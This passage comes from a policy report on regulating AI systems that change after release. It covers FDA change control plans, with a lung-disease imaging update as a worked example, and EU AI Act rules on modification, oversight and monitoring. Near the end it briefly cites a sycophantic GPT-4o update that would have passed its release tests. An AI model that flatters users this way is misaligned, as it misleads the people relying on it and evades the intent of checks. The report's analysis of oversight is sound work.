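The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that manufacturers must carry out updates exactly as specified, because the plan becomes part of the device's official description. A device that departs from its plan generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", which makes selling it illegal and allows the FDA to seek its seizure or a court order. These penalties are a strong deterrent, but they work only if the FDA finds out about the departure. Unlike a shield, which blocks forbidden actions, this procedure does not prevent a company from installing an unauthorised update.

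A company can't widen its own limits either, because changing the plan requires the FDA's authorisation. Soni's agent system similarly requires a person to approve any loosening of policy, but the FDA is outside the organisation that would benefit from the change.

The statute also limits gradual decline from one device to the next. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan. A competitor therefore can't use a version that has become slightly worse as the standard for its own product. A modified version can serve as the standard only after the FDA has reviewed and cleared it in a later submission.

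### An update to a lung-disease test

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors use it as an aid before resorting to invasive tests such as a biopsy. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update the company made under this plan.

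The first version uses only the CT scan. The update adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can breathe out after breathing in fully. If any of these is missing, the software uses the first version.

The plan covers only these two versions, so the company may not retrain the model freely. Even a version that used age but not lung capacity would fall outside the plan.

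The update's sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it flags, had to be significantly above 30%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it leaves unflagged, had to be significantly above 80%. The company also had to show with 95% confidence that neither figure had fallen by ten percentage points or more. It tested the old and new versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom appeared in the training data.

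| Result | First version | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it flagged (of 83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it left unflagged (of 217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The update passed. Its improvement was not statistically significant, but the plan required only that it not be much worse.

The fixed minimum limits how far repeated updates can lower performance, even with a margin of ten points. If the company uses the usual 5% significance level, a version must flag at least 33 of the 83 patients to show that its sensitivity is above 30%. The first version flagged 34, so a later one could flag at most one fewer and still pass.

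The choice of patients is a weaker point. Reusing the same group makes the comparison between versions more precise and spares the company a new clinical study. But the patients came from two US centres, their data date from 2005 to 2018, and 86% were White, so the results are limited evidence of how well either version works on today's patients elsewhere. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this was not an independent validation. If the company tests many more versions on the same 300 people, some may pass by luck.

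### How common the plans are

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of the 28 were radiology devices. This count does not measure the quality of the plans or how often devices with plans were later recalled.

Outsiders often lack the information to judge quality. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the required results, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets. Only 26 of the 168 devices' summaries gave even the race or ethnicity of the people in the data. Without this information, nobody outside the company and the FDA can tell whether an update has made a device worse for a minority.

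Manufacturers like the plans mainly because they save time. The FDA received Bayesian Health's application for a sepsis-warning system in March 2025 and cleared it nearly 14 months later, according to the agency's public database. That device has no change control plan. Applications for updates might go faster than those for new products, but a company that retrains its model every few months could not wait 14 months for each one. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that improvements could take years to reach patients under the earlier rules.

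*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a 2026 white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements to surgical software. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt PCCPs, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

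A change control plan deals with changes to the device, but a device can also perform worse while its software stays the same, for example when a hospital buys new scanners. Section 515C lets the FDA require a manufacturer to give notice if a device does not work as intended under its plan. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that the FDA issued draft guidance in 2025 that discusses monitoring for data drift, a gradual change in the data a system receives.

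### How the AI Act treats systems that keep learning

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as choosing job applicants or scoring borrowers. Others are safety components of regulated products or are regulated products themselves, as many medical devices are. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider, usually the developer, must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.

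A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Article 43(4) applies this idea to systems that continue to learn. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's preamble, adds that the provider must have assessed the change at that time.

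For a tool that ranks job applicants, the rules might work as follows:

| Change after release | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The tool learns from new applications every month, within limits that the provider assessed and documented | No |
| The tool learns in a way that the provider never planned, and its accuracy falls below the required level | Yes |
| The provider extends the tool to recommend whom to dismiss | Yes, if this was not planned, because the purpose has changed |
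| The provider redesigns the menu without affecting compliance | No |

The AI Act differs from the American system mainly in who approves the plan. The FDA reviews every change control plan itself. Under the AI Act, the providers of most systems that are high-risk because of their use carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Only biometric systems in this category currently involve outside assessors. The developer of a hiring tool will therefore both write the list of permitted changes and judge whether they are acceptable. An authority may examine the documents later but need not see them before the tool goes on sale.

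It is also unclear how precise the list must be. A developer might write only that the model "will adapt to new data" and then claim to have planned everything that followed. Recital 128 is a good argument against this, because nobody can meaningfully assess a change that vague. Companies, on the other hand, worry that an ordinary update will unexpectedly bring new duties. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a working group of companies preparing for the Act complains that the Act's definition of substantial modification is vague. The group was writing mainly about general-purpose models, but the same definition applies to high-risk systems.

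### Feedback loops, human oversight and monitoring

Even a precise list can't show how a system's decisions will affect the data it later learns from. For example, if a hiring tool learns from the results of job interviews, its mistakes can reinforce themselves, as a lender's wrongful refusals can. Article 15 of the Act requires developers of learning systems to eliminate or reduce this risk "as far as possible" and to take measures against any feedback loops that remain. The article sets no numerical limit, so developers and authorities will have to decide how much reduction is enough.

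To detect such a loop, a company may need applicants' ethnicity or other sensitive data whose use is restricted by data-protection law. In July 2026, the EU extended an exception to companies that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI. The exception lets them process this data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The new provision does not require them to look for bias.

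Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, recognise when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The companies and agencies that use the system must assign competent people to this work. But the Act does not say how many cases one person may oversee, so the welfare office in Basir's example could have a working stop button but no staff with enough time to decide whether to use it.

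After release, the provider must collect and review experience with the system to find problems that need correction. The plan for this monitoring is part of the technical documentation, so the provider designs the checks before release and carries them out during operation. Providers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore qualify, but to detect it, a monitoring plan would have to compare results across many applicants.

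### Which EU duties apply now

In July 2026, the EU postponed most of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation did not suspend duties that already applied (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*).

| Part of the AI Act | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025, with new bans on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
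| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026, with an extension to 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older generative systems |
| Requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The postponed requirements include the duties on feedback loops and human oversight. The rules on new assessments and on monitoring are in other parts of the Act, so formally they have applied since August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the EU has also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the assessment and monitoring rules seem to have little practical effect for now. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

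High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A developer could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell the same design to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

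This exemption protects companies from having to rebuild products that were legal when they released them. But it also gives them a reason not to redesign an old system, even if a redesign would make it fairer. The Omnibus does not specify whether a system's learning alone can amount to a significant change in design. If it can't, a hiring tool could come to behave very differently while remaining exempt.

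### Foreseeing changes and checking them

Approving changes in advance helps by limiting how a system may change and by keeping a particular company responsible for every version. Under the AI Act, a buyer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over responsibility for it, and the original developer generally has to supply documentation and technical help.

The outer limit is easiest to check when it allows very little adaptation. Fibresolve's plan is easy to understand because it permits one specific new version, but a system that changes once in two years is barely adaptive. A plan for a system that retrains every day would have to specify a test for new versions to pass instead of the versions themselves. Errors would then build up, as they do with any other update gate.

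Some changes are also hard to foresee. A medical device may use another company's language model, and that company may replace the model with little warning. The device manufacturer can't describe a change that its supplier has not announced. The amended AI Act will require written agreements in which suppliers promise the information and technical access that providers need to comply. These agreements should help providers find out about changes, but they won't let providers assess changes years ahead.

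The FDA is still working out how to regulate devices that use generative AI. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked about risk assessment, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. The paper received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, and it asks the FDA to consider the experience of the hospitals and clinicians who would use these devices.

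Both legal systems rely heavily on the manufacturer's own tests. The FDA reviews the test method in advance, but the company runs the test and records the result. Fixing the pass mark beforehand prevents a company under commercial pressure from lowering it after a disappointing result, but does nothing about harms that the test leaves out. For example, the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have passed under a plan based on OpenAI's release tests for that model.

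Approving changes in advance also saves regulators work, since one review can cover many versions. But the review has to be more careful, because a mistake in the plan can affect every later update. Regulators need enough staff and technical standards to do this well. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.
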